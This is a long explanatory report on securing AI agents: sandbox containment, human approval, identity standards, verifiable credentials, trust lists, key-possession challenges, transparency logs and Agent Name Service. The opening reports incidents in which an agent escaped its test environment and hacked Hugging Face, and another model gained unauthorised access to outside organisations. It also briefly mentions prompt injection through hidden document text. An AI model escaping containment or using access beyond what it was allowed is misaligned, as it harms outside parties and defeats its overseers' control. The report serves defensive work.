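If a test agent's machine can reach the internet, the agent needs tight limits even when its orders and money are fake, because it can affect real systems outside the test. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on two incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report as saying that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents.

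The European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act since August, considered those documents insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

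These incidents show that calling a system a test environment doesn't protect anyone outside it. Operators also know least about an agent while they are testing it, because the test is how they find out how it behaves. The agents involved were far more capable than a refund agent needs to be, so the incidents don't show how often an ordinary business agent would leave its sandbox.

US agencies responded with ten voluntary practices in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It recommends giving a test agent only the access its task requires, sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist,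 and building a way to stop the agent quickly. It also recommends running each test on single-use infrastructure where possible, which also prevents one run from leaving files or messages for the next.

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes. A retailer should therefore test the sandbox before putting an agent in it. A simple script can try to contact an unlisted address, read a file outside the container and use a production service. All three attempts should fail and appear in the log. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening the containment after an incident, before restarting the agent.

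Their guidance also covers near-misses, in which nothing went wrong but something foreseeably could have. If the test script reached the real payment service and only a missing password stopped it, the retailer should treat that as a containment fault. The guidance does not count an action as a "control incident" if an attacker instructed the agent to take it, for example through text hidden in a document. Operators should still record these actions, because the same allowlist has to stop them.

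### Asking a person for approval

A person can catch mistakes that permissions and containment let through, such as a refund for an undamaged kettle, but only if she examines the request. NIST warns that agents that ask too often teach people to click "allow" without reading. It compares this with attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. The post includes no measurements of how quickly approval fatigue sets in with agents, but the comparison is plausible because the person's task is much the same in both cases.

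If a manager has to approve every tool call the refund agent makes, approval soon becomes a formality. At three calls per request, she faces 30,000 prompts a month, almost all for harmless lookups. Spending 20 seconds on each would take 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. If the agent asks only about third claims and legal threats, and there are 100 of those a month, she can spend three minutes on each and finish in five hours.

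The prompt should show the facts the manager needs, such as the order record, the photograph, the amount and the customer's earlier claims. These should come from the retailer's systems, because the agent's own summary may contain the mistake she is supposed to catch. Her approval should cover only that refund and lapse if the amount or the order changes. The retailer can occasionally include a test request that managers should refuse, to find out whether they are still reading the prompts.

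A person can also approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions that model providers are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions once and the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from them. This would suit a manager who wants the agent to settle 30 complaints about the same faulty batch of kettles. The plan could specify the order numbers and a total budget, and the gateway could enforce both.

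Requests for human input can also be used to collect passwords. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets software ask the user for more information partway through a task. If the user replies with a password, the agent can use it to impersonate them. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

### The state of the NCCoE project

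Most of these standards predate AI agents, and companies still lack tested instructions for combining them. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, plans to provide some. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project based on SPIFFE, OAuth, MCP and several related standards. They asked how an agent should prove it is authorized to take a specific action, and how a company can apply least privilege (granting only the access a task requires) when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take.

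The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a November conference session. The NCCoE has published a summary of these responses on an online resource hub, and NIST's August post takes its topics from them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the August post's series in October.

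NCCoE's project page has since replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and the project is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page still describes ordinary business agents that take actions with limited supervision, so the new name doesn't narrow the subject to unusually powerful systems. The page lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. In November, Galluzzo's session still described the demonstration as planned.

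Responses to a separate NIST request, on agent security, suggest broad agreement on the direction. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found that commenters widely considered established security principles relevant to agents but in need of adaptation. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists companies, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, that called for agents to have their own verifiable identities and narrowly defined authority. Many of these companies sell identity or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from neutral parties.

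The technical standards are also still changing. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identity as a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops OAuth. Two working groups discussed it, and a separate session considered how to trace actions that one agent delegates to another. A retailer can use SPIFFE and short-lived OAuth tokens now, but should expect to replace whatever it builds for longer chains of agents.

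The NCCoE's first phase will cover agents inside a single enterprise, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so a payment company or courier deciding whether to accept the retailer's agent will have to look elsewhere for guidance.

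## Issuing a trust credential

A courier or payment company deciding whether to deal with the refund agent can ask for a trust credential. Anyone with a key pair can sign a credential, so its reliability depends on the evidence the issuer gathered before signing.

### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence the issuer needs | Who can know it | How it can be false although the signature is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
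| Legal operator | Company register; identity check on an officer | The register and the company | An impostor posed as the officer, or the company has since sold the business |
| Control of a key or domain | A fresh challenge that only the controller can answer | Anyone who runs the check | A thief copied the key later, or the domain lapsed |
| Configuration | The files behind the manifest's digests | The operator; for a hosted model, its provider | The operator runs something else, or the provider changed the model |
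| Delegated authority | A mandate from an officer entitled to give it | The company | The officer exceeded her powers, or the company has cut the limit |
| Test results | Traces and grades from runs the issuer controlled | Whoever ran the tests | The test cases were unrepresentative, or the grader made mistakes |
| Conformity with a management standard | Documents, interviews and sampled records | The auditor, in part | Staff ignore the procedures, or the agent falls outside the audit |

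Control of a key is the easiest claim to establish. The testing firm sends the agent's software a random number to sign and checks the signature. The number has to be new each time, or an impostor could replay an old signature. To check control of a domain, the firm asks the retailer to publish a random string at an agreed place on its site. Neither check shows who controls the key or domain, so a fraudster who registered a domain one letter different from the retailer's would pass.

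Verifying the legal operator requires human checks. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which the Financial Stability Board founded in 2014, oversees LEIs, codes that identify companies in a public database. It also runs a digitally signed counterpart, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), a vLEI issuer verifies the identities of the company and a designated representative. The company then appoints further representatives, who sign for it as a group, presumably so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign on its behalf.

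Even a careful check goes out of date. A company has to renew its LEI every year, and GLEIF put the overall renewal rate at 57.1% in the second quarter of 2026. An issuer that relies on an LEI should therefore check that the company has renewed it.

The testing firm can check the configuration by recomputing the digests of the instructions and tool descriptions from the files. It cannot hash a hosted model, so it has only the provider's version name. The firm should also build the test copy itself from those files, because a retailer could otherwise submit one configuration for the credential and a different one for testing.

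Only the retailer knows what it has authorised the agent to do. An outside issuer can confirm that the person who signed the mandate is the head of customer service, but it cannot independently check whether the refund limit is still $200.

These claims also become outdated at different rates. The retailer may keep the same legal name for decades, edit the agent's instructions every week and change its refund limit overnight. A single credential covering all three would need replacing at every change, so separate credentials that refer to each other are more practical.

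### A credential for the refund agent

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a common format called the Verifiable Credentials Data Model. A credential from the testing firm might contain the following simplified fields, shown with invented values.

| Field | Value | What it tells the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Verifiable credential; agent test result | Which other fields to expect |
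| Issuer | did:web:testingfirm.example | Whose public key to use |
| Subject identifier | did:web:retailer.example:refund-agent | Which agent the claims describe |
| Operator | The retailer's LEI | The firm relied on the retailer's vLEI and did not investigate the company itself |
| Manifest hash | SHA-256 digest beginning 7be2 | Which configuration the firm tested |
| Test | Refund Conduct Test, version 2.1, 23–27 November 2026 | Which cases and pass marks applied |
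| Result | 500 runs, 0 safety violations, 471 correct outcomes, first attempt | How much evidence there is |
| Scope | Refunds up to $200 on the retailer's own orders, in English, with the rule monitor on | Where the result applies |
| Valid from and until | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 | When the firm stops standing behind it |
| Status address | The firm's status list, entry 4417 | Where to find out whether the firm has withdrawn it |
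| Proof | The firm's signature | That nobody has altered the other fields |

The W3C model defines the outer fields, such as the issuer, dates, status and proof, but leaves the claims about the subject to the issuer. A credential containing only the claim "safe: true" could still conform to the model. The testing firm therefore has to define "manifest hash", "test", "result" and "scope" itself and publish the definitions.

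The sample size matters because zero violations in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6% (the 95% upper bound), which would mean 60 violations a month at 10,000 requests a month. A credential that recorded only "passed" would not show whether the agent had been tested in 20 runs or 20,000.

The issuer should also record every test attempt, including those the applicant abandoned, because repeated attempts make a clean result more likely. Suppose the agent breaks a safety rule in 0.2% of runs. It has a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of getting through 500 runs without a violation. If the retailer can take the test three times and show only the best result, the chance rises to 75%.

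The scope field mentions the rule monitor because the firm tested the agent and the monitor together. If the retailer switches the monitor off, the result no longer applies. Such changes can happen well before the credential expires. If the retailer edits the instructions on 2 December, the credential will still have almost three months left but will describe an agent that no longer runs.

The retailer might not want to show the courier everything in this credential, such as the 29 runs with a wrong outcome. Otsuka and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a holder prove one statement from a credential without revealing the rest. For instance, the retailer could prove that it holds a valid test credential for refunds up to $200. The courier should still insist on seeing the fields it needs to judge the result, because selective disclosure also lets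 a holder leave out unfavourable results.

### Decentralised identifiers and domain names

The subject identifier in the sample is a decentralised identifier, or DID. Every DID has three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string that the method turns into a short document listing public keys. No central office has to issue DIDs. The methods differ in where the keys come from, and Vouched, an identity verification company, describes two that suit agents.

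The did:key method derives the identifier from the agent's public key. A verifier can recover the key from the identifier without contacting a server, which is convenient for an agent that exists for only ten minutes. But the key can never change. If a thief copies the private key, the retailer has to give the agent a new identifier, and every credential issued to the old one becomes useless.

With did:web, the identifier contains a domain name, and the verifier downloads the document from a fixed place on that domain. The retailer can replace a stolen key and keep the identifier, but someone who took over retailer.example could publish their own key and pose as the agent. The vLEI avoids this dependence on the domain by keeping a signed log of every key change, which a verifier can follow from the original key to the current one. However, it needs more specialised infrastructure.

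Instead of using DIDs, a retailer can publish a description of the agent on its own website. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, this description is called an Agent Card. It lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements, and the operator may sign it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the card is self-declared, so a dishonest operator can list skills the agent lacks. A did:web identifier alone doesn't prevent false claims either, but other issuers can attach credentials to it in a standard format.

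For the refund agent, did:web is probably enough, since the payment company already knows the retailer's domain from their contract. Building the configuration into the identifier as well would be a mistake. One framework that Otsuka and colleagues cite puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the DID document, so that any modification invalidates the agent's identity. A retailer using a hosted model can't compute this hash because it has no access to the parameters. Even if it could, the agent would lose its identity at each update, along with the payment company's record of its conduct. Keeping the manifest hash in a separate credential avoids both problems.

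### What the current schemes vouch for

The vLEI is a credential for a company and for the people who hold roles in it. Kech (2026) explains in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* why this matters for agents. A hardware key can tie an agent to a device, but it doesn't show whether the agent works for a licensed importer, for example, or whether whoever authorised it had the right to do so. The distinction is sound, though Kech has an interest in the argument as GLEIF's chief executive.

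GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an Agent Mandate Credential to extend the chain to software. In its main example, a finance chief who holds a role credential issues a treasury agent a mandate with a transaction limit and an end date. The agent presents the whole chain, from company to officer to mandate, with each payment instruction. The retailer's head of customer service could do the same for refunds of up to $200. The mandate is still a proposal whose exact fields nobody has defined, and the working paper leaves open whether an agent may pass its mandate on to another agent. Hood's *AGTP-LEI* (2026), an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in October, also uses vLEI role credentials to connect a company to its agents.

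GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine qualified issuers, the newest of which qualified on 12 October 2026. The list shows who can issue a vLEI, but not how many companies hold one or use one with agents. The older LEI is much more common, with nearly 3 million active codes according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) addresses a different situation, in which a person sends an agent to a business that has never dealt with it. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare it to a power of attorney. The agent presents proof of its own identity, a credential identifying the user, and a credential from the user that sets out what the agent may do. If a customer's shopping agent asked a retailer for a refund, for example, the retailer could use these to check that the customer had sent the agent and allowed it to settle the claim.

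Keisner and Hobbs also claim that KYA-OS answers a fourth question, whether the agent can be trusted, but none of the three proofs provides evidence of that. They acknowledge in the same post that services still need their own monitoring and defences against abuse. A business should also ask which level of the scheme an agent supports. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), Level 1 works with existing login tokens, and the scheme includes full DID verification and revocation only from Level 2.

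Vouched donated KYA-OS to the foundation in March, and version 1.0.0 of the specification has since appeared. There is little evidence of its use. Keisner and Hobbs mention one online merchant that let agents complete purchases with related tools. In their announcement of version 1.0.0, Vouched and the foundation report nearly 10,000 unique visitors to the protocol's resources, which shows interest but is weak evidence of deployment.

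*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts, the credential with the broadest contents. It is a signed description of an agent's addresses, skills, performance and certifications, which other agents would look up through a shared index. Each authority would govern its own "trust zone", such as an industry or a region. A verifier could accept only issuers on its own list or require at least two independent audits. The paper reports no deployments.

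The example record in *Beyond DNS* shows how little a verifier can learn from a signed description. It describes an imaginary Salesforce translation agent with a certification level of "verified", issued by Salesforce itself. The agent has a performance score of 4.8, with no scale, test name or number of runs. The auditor is "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which appears to be a program, and its last audit took place two weeks after the certificate was issued. The record is only an illustration, but the format would allow a real operator to publish one like it.

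Audit-based certification starts from an organisation's controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects problems. A certificate covers that management system. The retailer could hold one and still deploy a refund agent that skips the order check, though it should have a procedure for detecting this.

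AIUC-1 is a standard for agents themselves. *axigetik*, the consultancy Cabahu's description of its support service, reports that the standard has 51 requirements and calls for a review of controls every year and technical testing at least every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. Both companies sell services related to the standard. Even if their descriptions are accurate, a retailer that edits its agent's instructions every week would go through about 13 configurations between quarterly tests.

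| Scheme | What it vouches for | Who signs or certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLEI | A company and its officers' roles | Qualified issuers; the company, for some roles | Anything about the agent |
| Agent Mandate Credential (proposed) | What an officer has authorised an agent to do | The officer | Whether the agent keeps to it |
| KYA-OS | The agent's identifier, its user and the user's instructions | The user, for the delegation | Configuration and test results |
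| AgentFacts | Addresses, skills, performance, certifications | Issuers in each trust zone, possibly the operator | How anyone measured the performance |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards and the operator's controls | Auditors accredited by AIUC | Changes between tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification bodies | Whether a particular agent works |

The payment company would need at least two of these. A vLEI with a mandate would identify the retailer and the limits of the agent's authority. A test credential or an AIUC-1 certificate would provide some evidence of how the agent behaves. An audit certificate is normally a document for people to read, so an issuer would have to convert it into a credential with a scope, a date and a status address before software could use it.

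### Who pays the issuer, and what the auditor can inspect

A self-signed claim is acceptable when the signer would bear the loss if the claim were false, or when only the signer knows whether it is true. For example, when the retailer signs a mandate for refunds up to $200, the payment company can hold the retailer to that limit in a dispute. This reasoning does not extend to test results the retailer signs itself, because the retailer gains from a good score while the payment company bears part of the risk.

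GLEIF's working paper discusses three possible issuers for claims about an agent's configuration, such as which container it runs in and the hash of its software image. The cloud provider has the most direct knowledge of these facts, but it would first have to join GLEIF's scheme. A third-party service could specialise in the work, but that would add another party to trust. The company using the agent could also collect the facts from its cloud provider and sign them itself, which the paper describes as the most realistic option for now. Outsiders would then have only the company's word that the cloud provider supplied those facts.

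Hiring an outside issuer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the applicant usually pays. An issuer that fails too many agents may lose customers to a more lenient one. Even honest issuers make mistakes that an applicant can exploit. If each of three firms has an independent 10% chance of passing an unfit agent, a retailer that applies to all three has a 27% chance of getting at least one credential. The payment company sees the pass but not any refusals. Issuers could counter this by recording each application in a shared log before testing starts.

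An auditor can check only what it has access to. With only documents, it can establish that the retailer has a rule against refunds without an order check. With the logs, it can look for refunds that broke the rule, and with the production configuration, it can compare the manifest with the files in use. The applicant can still narrow the audit by choosing what to submit. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which of its systems are audited. The retailer could get a certificate for a cautious agent that answers delivery questions, then advertise itself as certified while its refund agent remained untested. A credential should therefore name the audited agent and the tools it had.

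Accreditation means that another body examines the issuer. ISO/IEC 42001 has an established system for this. ANAB, a US accreditation board that doesn't sell the certificates, has accredited the audit firm Schellman for that standard. Schellman was also the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, but its accreditation there comes from AIUC, the company that runs the standard. AIUC also does the technical testing, while the vendor chooses the audit firm. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same division of work, with BSI auditing the operational controls. This division gives the auditor less influence over the test results, but no outside accreditor checks AIUC's own work.

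### Open issuance or accredited issuers

Under open issuance, anyone may issue credentials and each verifier decides which issuers to trust. Speed is a strong argument for it. GLEIF's working paper predicts that agents will work in groups, often for short periods and on narrow tasks, so operators will have to issue and withdraw authority frequently and sometimes "on the fly". A retailer that starts a helper agent for two minutes cannot wait for an outside firm to approve the agent's mandate. Open issuance also lets a small specialist, such as a laboratory that tests only refund agents, compete on the quality of its tests without first paying for accreditation.

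Anyone can create an issuer for free, so a fraudster could set up ten testing firms in an afternoon, each with its own DID, and have them vouch for one another. A payment company that receives credentials from hundreds of unfamiliar issuers would have to investigate each one. In practice, it would probably accept credentials only from a few well-known issuers, which would leave small laboratories no better off than under accreditation.

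Whether a credential follows an open standard is a separate question from who may issue it, although supporters of open issuance sometimes cite the success of open standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the industry group behind passkeys, argues that no single company should underpin how agents are identified. An open standard prevents that by letting any software read a credential, but it doesn't determine who should be allowed to certify a company's identity or an agent's test results.

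Accreditation spares the payment company most of the investigation because the company can rely on one list of issuers. An issuer that signs false claims risks losing its place on the list. The vLEI works this way under GLEIF, which is overseen by a committee of public authorities.

Critics can answer that accreditation covers an issuer's procedures, not each claim it signs, and doesn't change who pays. Each vLEI issuer sets its own fees. GLEIF's fee income, $18.6 million in 2025, came from a fixed charge on every LEI, so it too gains when issuers sign up more companies. Accreditation can also restrict supply. The scheme is worldwide but has only nine issuers, six of which joined from the Asia-Pacific region in 2025. An accreditor also needs an agreed method to check issuers against. Agent testing, unlike company registration, doesn't have one yet, so accrediting test firms now could make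 weak tests look official.

The better choice depends on the claim. A payment company has good reason to require an accredited issuer for the retailer's legal identity, because the method for checking it is mature and a mistake would undermine every other claim. It can let the retailer sign the agent's mandate, as the proposed Agent Mandate Credential does. For test results, it should for now consider the number of runs, the test cases and the attempts rather than the issuer's status, and ask for the traces if a large contract depends on the results.

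## Checking a credential from outside

Suppose the retailer signs up with a second payment company, whose software has never dealt with the refund agent. The agent connects, presents the testing firm's credential and requests a $60 refund on order 5512. The payment company is the verifier, and it should take seven steps before it pays.

| Step | What the payment company checks | What can happen if it skips the step |
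|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | The file is an agent test credential with every required field | The testing firm's signed receipt for an application passes as a test result |
| 2. Signature | The signature matches the testing firm's current public key | The holder changes "$200" to "$2000" |
| 3. Issuer | The firm is on the payment company's list for test results | A fraudster invents a testing firm and signs with its key |
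| 4. Dates and status | Today falls between 1 December and 1 March, and the firm hasn't withdrawn entry 4417 | An agent keeps using a credential that the firm withdrew after finding a grading error |
| 5. Possession | The agent signs a fresh challenge with the key of the agent named in the credential | A thief presents a copy, or the warehouse agent presents the refund agent's credential |
| 6. Scope | The request is a refund of at most $200 on one of the retailer's own orders | An agent tested on small refunds makes a $5,000 payment |
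| 7. Record | The log contains what the company checked and what it decided | The company can't explain the payment later |

If any check fails, the payment company should refuse the request instead of continuing with a warning. To check a signature with did:web, the company's software downloads the issuer's key from an address determined by the credential, so a stranger could make the software contact any address. The software can avoid this by looking up the issuer's name on its list before it downloads anything.

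### Which issuers to accept

A matching signature shows which key signed the credential, but not whether the signer knew anything about the claim. The payment company therefore needs a trust list, which names the issuers it accepts for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Accepted issuer | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent | A qualified vLEI issuer | The company has renewed its LEI |
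| What the agent may do | An officer of the operator | Her own role credential is valid |
| Test results | Two named testing firms | At least 500 runs, with all attempts reported |

The list has to tie each issuer to the claims it can vouch for. Otherwise a testing firm could also vouch for a company's legal identity, which it never investigated. The second row needs a chain of checks. The head of customer service signed the agent's mandate, so the payment company has to verify her role credential, then her company's credential, and then find that credential's issuer on the list. If it skipped the role credential, any employee could authorise refunds.

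Verifiers would like to share the work of keeping such a list. In the design by Raskar and colleagues, the authorities for different industries or regions can sign each other's keys, so a verifier that accepts one authority can also accept issuers from another's zone. This saves effort, but it lets more parties vouch for agents, including some the payment company has never heard of. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who should decide which issuers are trustworthy. It suggests adapting the EU's eIDAS regulation, which provides a legal framework for monitoring trusted issuers and sharing lists of them but covers people and organisations, not agents.

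### Proving possession of the key

A credential is a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, accordingly assume that issuers are honest but that attackers replay and misuse genuine credentials. Their remedy is the usual one, a fresh challenge:

1. The payment company generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent's software signs the credential, the nonce and the payment company's identifier with the agent's private key.
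3. The payment company finds the agent's public key through the subject identifier in the credential and checks the signature.
4. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the identifier is its own.

The nonce stops a thief from replaying an old answer. The identifier stops a different attack, in which a dishonest verifier relays another verifier's challenge. Suppose someone has hacked the courier. When the refund agent connects to the courier, the hacker connects to the payment company, receives its nonce and passes it to the agent as the courier's own. The agent signs it, and the hacker forwards the answer to the payment company. If the signed text names the courier, the payment company can reject it. The EWC Consortium, a European digital wallet project, requires both the nonce and the identifier in its rules for presenting credentials.

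Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The warehouse agent has its own key and can sign any challenge correctly, so if the payment company accepts whatever public key the presenter supplies, the warehouse agent can present the refund agent's credential and pass.

Another mistake is to check for a key proof only when the presenter has sent one. SD-JWT, a credential format that became an IETF standard in November 2025, makes the proof optional, so a thief can strip it from a stolen presentation and send the rest. The standard requires verifiers to decide whether they need a proof before they look at the presentation.

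The challenge checks for the private key at only one moment, so the agent should also sign the refund request with that key. Otherwise, someone who took over the connection afterwards could send a different request. A thief who has copied the key would still pass, so the verifier needs other evidence that the tested software holds it.

### Comparing the request with the scope

The payment company can compare the amount with the $200 limit and check that the order belongs to the retailer. It cannot tell from a request whether the retailer's rule monitor is on, although under the credential the test result holds only when the monitor is on. For that, it has to rely on its contract with the retailer or ask for more evidence.

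When several credentials apply, the agent should follow the narrowest limit. If the mandate allows $50 and the test covered refunds up to $200, the agent may refund up to $50. Neither limit restricts the total refunded, so the payment company also needs its own daily limit.

The record of each decision should include the credential's digest, the issuer key, the result and time of the status check, the signed answer to the challenge, and the version of the trust list. If the testing firm announces on 20 December that someone stole its signing key on 10 December, the payment company can use these records to find every payment since the theft that relied on that key.

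### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

A verifier cannot easily tell when an issuer's key has been stolen, because false credentials signed with it pass the signature check and the issuer is on the list of trusted issuers. The web had this problem in 2011, when browsers accepted certificates from hundreds of certificate authorities, any of which could vouch for almost any website.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked some of the certificates, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. In late August, Google's Chrome browser exposed the certificate by warning a user in Iran, which it could do because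 Google had built its own sites' keys into the browser. Browsers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

Google had no general way to find out that another company had issued a certificate in its name, so its engineers designed Certificate Transparency. Under this system, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs that anyone can search. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018.

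The same arrangement would work for agents. Suppose an employee at the testing firm secretly signs a credential for a fraudster's agent in the retailer's name, and the payment company accepts only credentials that come with proof of logging. The payment company will refuse the credential unless the fraudster logs it, and if he does, the retailer can find it by searching the log for its own name. The log can't stop the employee from signing a false credential, and the retailer will discover it only if the retailer, or a service it pays, searches the new entries.

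### A hash tree with four entries

A log may hold millions of entries. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a verifier check one entry without downloading them all. It combines the digests of the entries in pairs and keeps pairing the results until one digest, the root, remains.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It combines a left digest a with a right digest b by calculating 7a + 3b and keeping the last two digits. Suppose four credentials have the digests 17, 42, 58 and 91.

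| Part of the tree | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch (entries 1 and 2) | 7 × 17 + 3 × 42 = 245 | 45 |
| Right branch (entries 3 and 4) | 7 × 58 + 3 × 91 = 679 | 79 |
| Root | 7 × 45 + 3 × 79 = 552 | 52 |

The log's operator signs and publishes the root, 52. The refund agent's credential is entry 3. To prove that the log contains it, the operator supplies two digests, 91 for the neighbouring entry and 45 for the left branch. The payment company hashes the credential itself and gets 58. It combines 58 with 91 to get 79, then 45 with 79 to get 52, which matches the signed root.

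If someone altered the credential and its digest became 60, the same steps would give 93 and then 94, and the proof would fail. The toy tree has only 100 possible digests, so a forger could easily find another credential that fits it. Real logs therefore use a function such as SHA-256.

Each level of the tree adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n digests, rounded up. A million entries require 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and a billion require 30, or 960 bytes.

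The tree also lets outsiders check that the operator hasn't changed earlier entries. Suppose the log grows to eight entries, and the four new ones combine to 36. The new root is 7 × 52 + 3 × 36 = 472, shortened to its last two digits, 72. Anyone who kept the old root, 52, can ask for the 36 and repeat this calculation to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. This is called a consistency proof.

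### What a log cannot show

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the entry is true. If the testing firm graded the refund agent's runs carelessly, the log will preserve the mistake. The log also keeps old entries, so the proof remains valid after the firm withdraws the credential. The verifier therefore still has to check the credential's status.

A dishonest operator could keep two trees. It could show the payment company a root that covers the fraudster's credential, and show the retailer a root that doesn't. Each tree would be consistent by itself. To catch this, the retailer and the payment company have to compare the roots they received, or the operator has to publish each root somewhere it doesn't control.

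### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) combines most of these parts in one design. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), described a directory in which agents could find and authenticate each other. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) simplified the names and added a transparency log. Under the v2 draft, the refund agent might be called ans://v1.4.0.refunds.retailer.example, which contains its version and domain.

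To register it, the retailer sends a registration authority the name, the agent's address and a certificate request. The authority checks that the retailer controls the domain, using a challenge like the testing firm's. It then obtains an identity certificate for this version of the agent and sends a signed record of the registration to the log. The log returns a receipt containing the inclusion proof and the log's signature. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number, a new certificate and a new log entry.

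A verifier can choose how much to check. At the Bronze level, it checks the ordinary web certificate. Silver adds a comparison with a signed record in the domain name system, and Gold adds a check of the log. The levels describe what the verifier checked, so two companies dealing with the same agent may reach different levels.

GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source implementation, includes an offline verifier. It reads a receipt and a trusted copy of the log's public key from files, recomputes the path to the root, and checks the signature. Because a receipt doesn't record later events, the log also issues signed status tokens that expire after one hour.

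Courtney and colleagues open with the example of a payment agent that must send $50,000 to a supplier and meets an impostor with a valid certificate for a look-alike domain. Basic registration wouldn't stop the impostor, who could register the look-alike domain, appear in the log and pass all three levels. The supplier might spot the entry by searching for similar names, or the payment agent could require a company identifier such as an LEI, which is optional in ANS.

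The same company may also run both the registration authority and the log. The draft acknowledges that its safeguards don't hold if the two collude, and proposes publishing the log's roots on an independent ledger.

Fallbacks create another weakness. If the log is unreachable, the draft has the caller drop to the Silver checks and record the downgrade, so an attacker who can block access to the log can force the weaker test. Docs.rs' *ans-verify 0.1.3*, the documentation of a verification library, describes a configurable fallback for missing receipts, and by default the library accepts log addresses on any domain. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination of certificates, domain records and a log, but its design rejects an agent whose verification fails. A payment company should also reject such agents, and accept only logs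 it has chosen, because delaying a refund costs less than paying one to an impostor.

ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations. The foundation calls it an open standard, but the published specifications are drafts under active development, according to the project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. The software was also unfinished when GoDaddy described it in June. Its quick-start settings accepted any domain records without checking them, and GoDaddy still listed connecting a real domain challenge as future work. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it has a commercial interest in tying agents' identities to them.

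### When language models ran the checks

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested what happens when the agents' own language models carry out the security procedure. They built two pairs of agents, each pair using different agent software. Each agent had a DID, whose public keys were on a shared ledger, and a digital wallet that held its private key and credentials.

A new agent started with a basic credential that identified it only as an agent of its group. It showed this to an issuing agent in the same group, which proved its own identity and then issued a fuller credential. Agents from different groups used the fuller credentials to authenticate each other at the start of a conversation over Google's A2A protocol. Ordinary software tools created and checked the signatures. The models followed written instructions to decide which step came next and to pass the credentials between the tools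 and the other agent.

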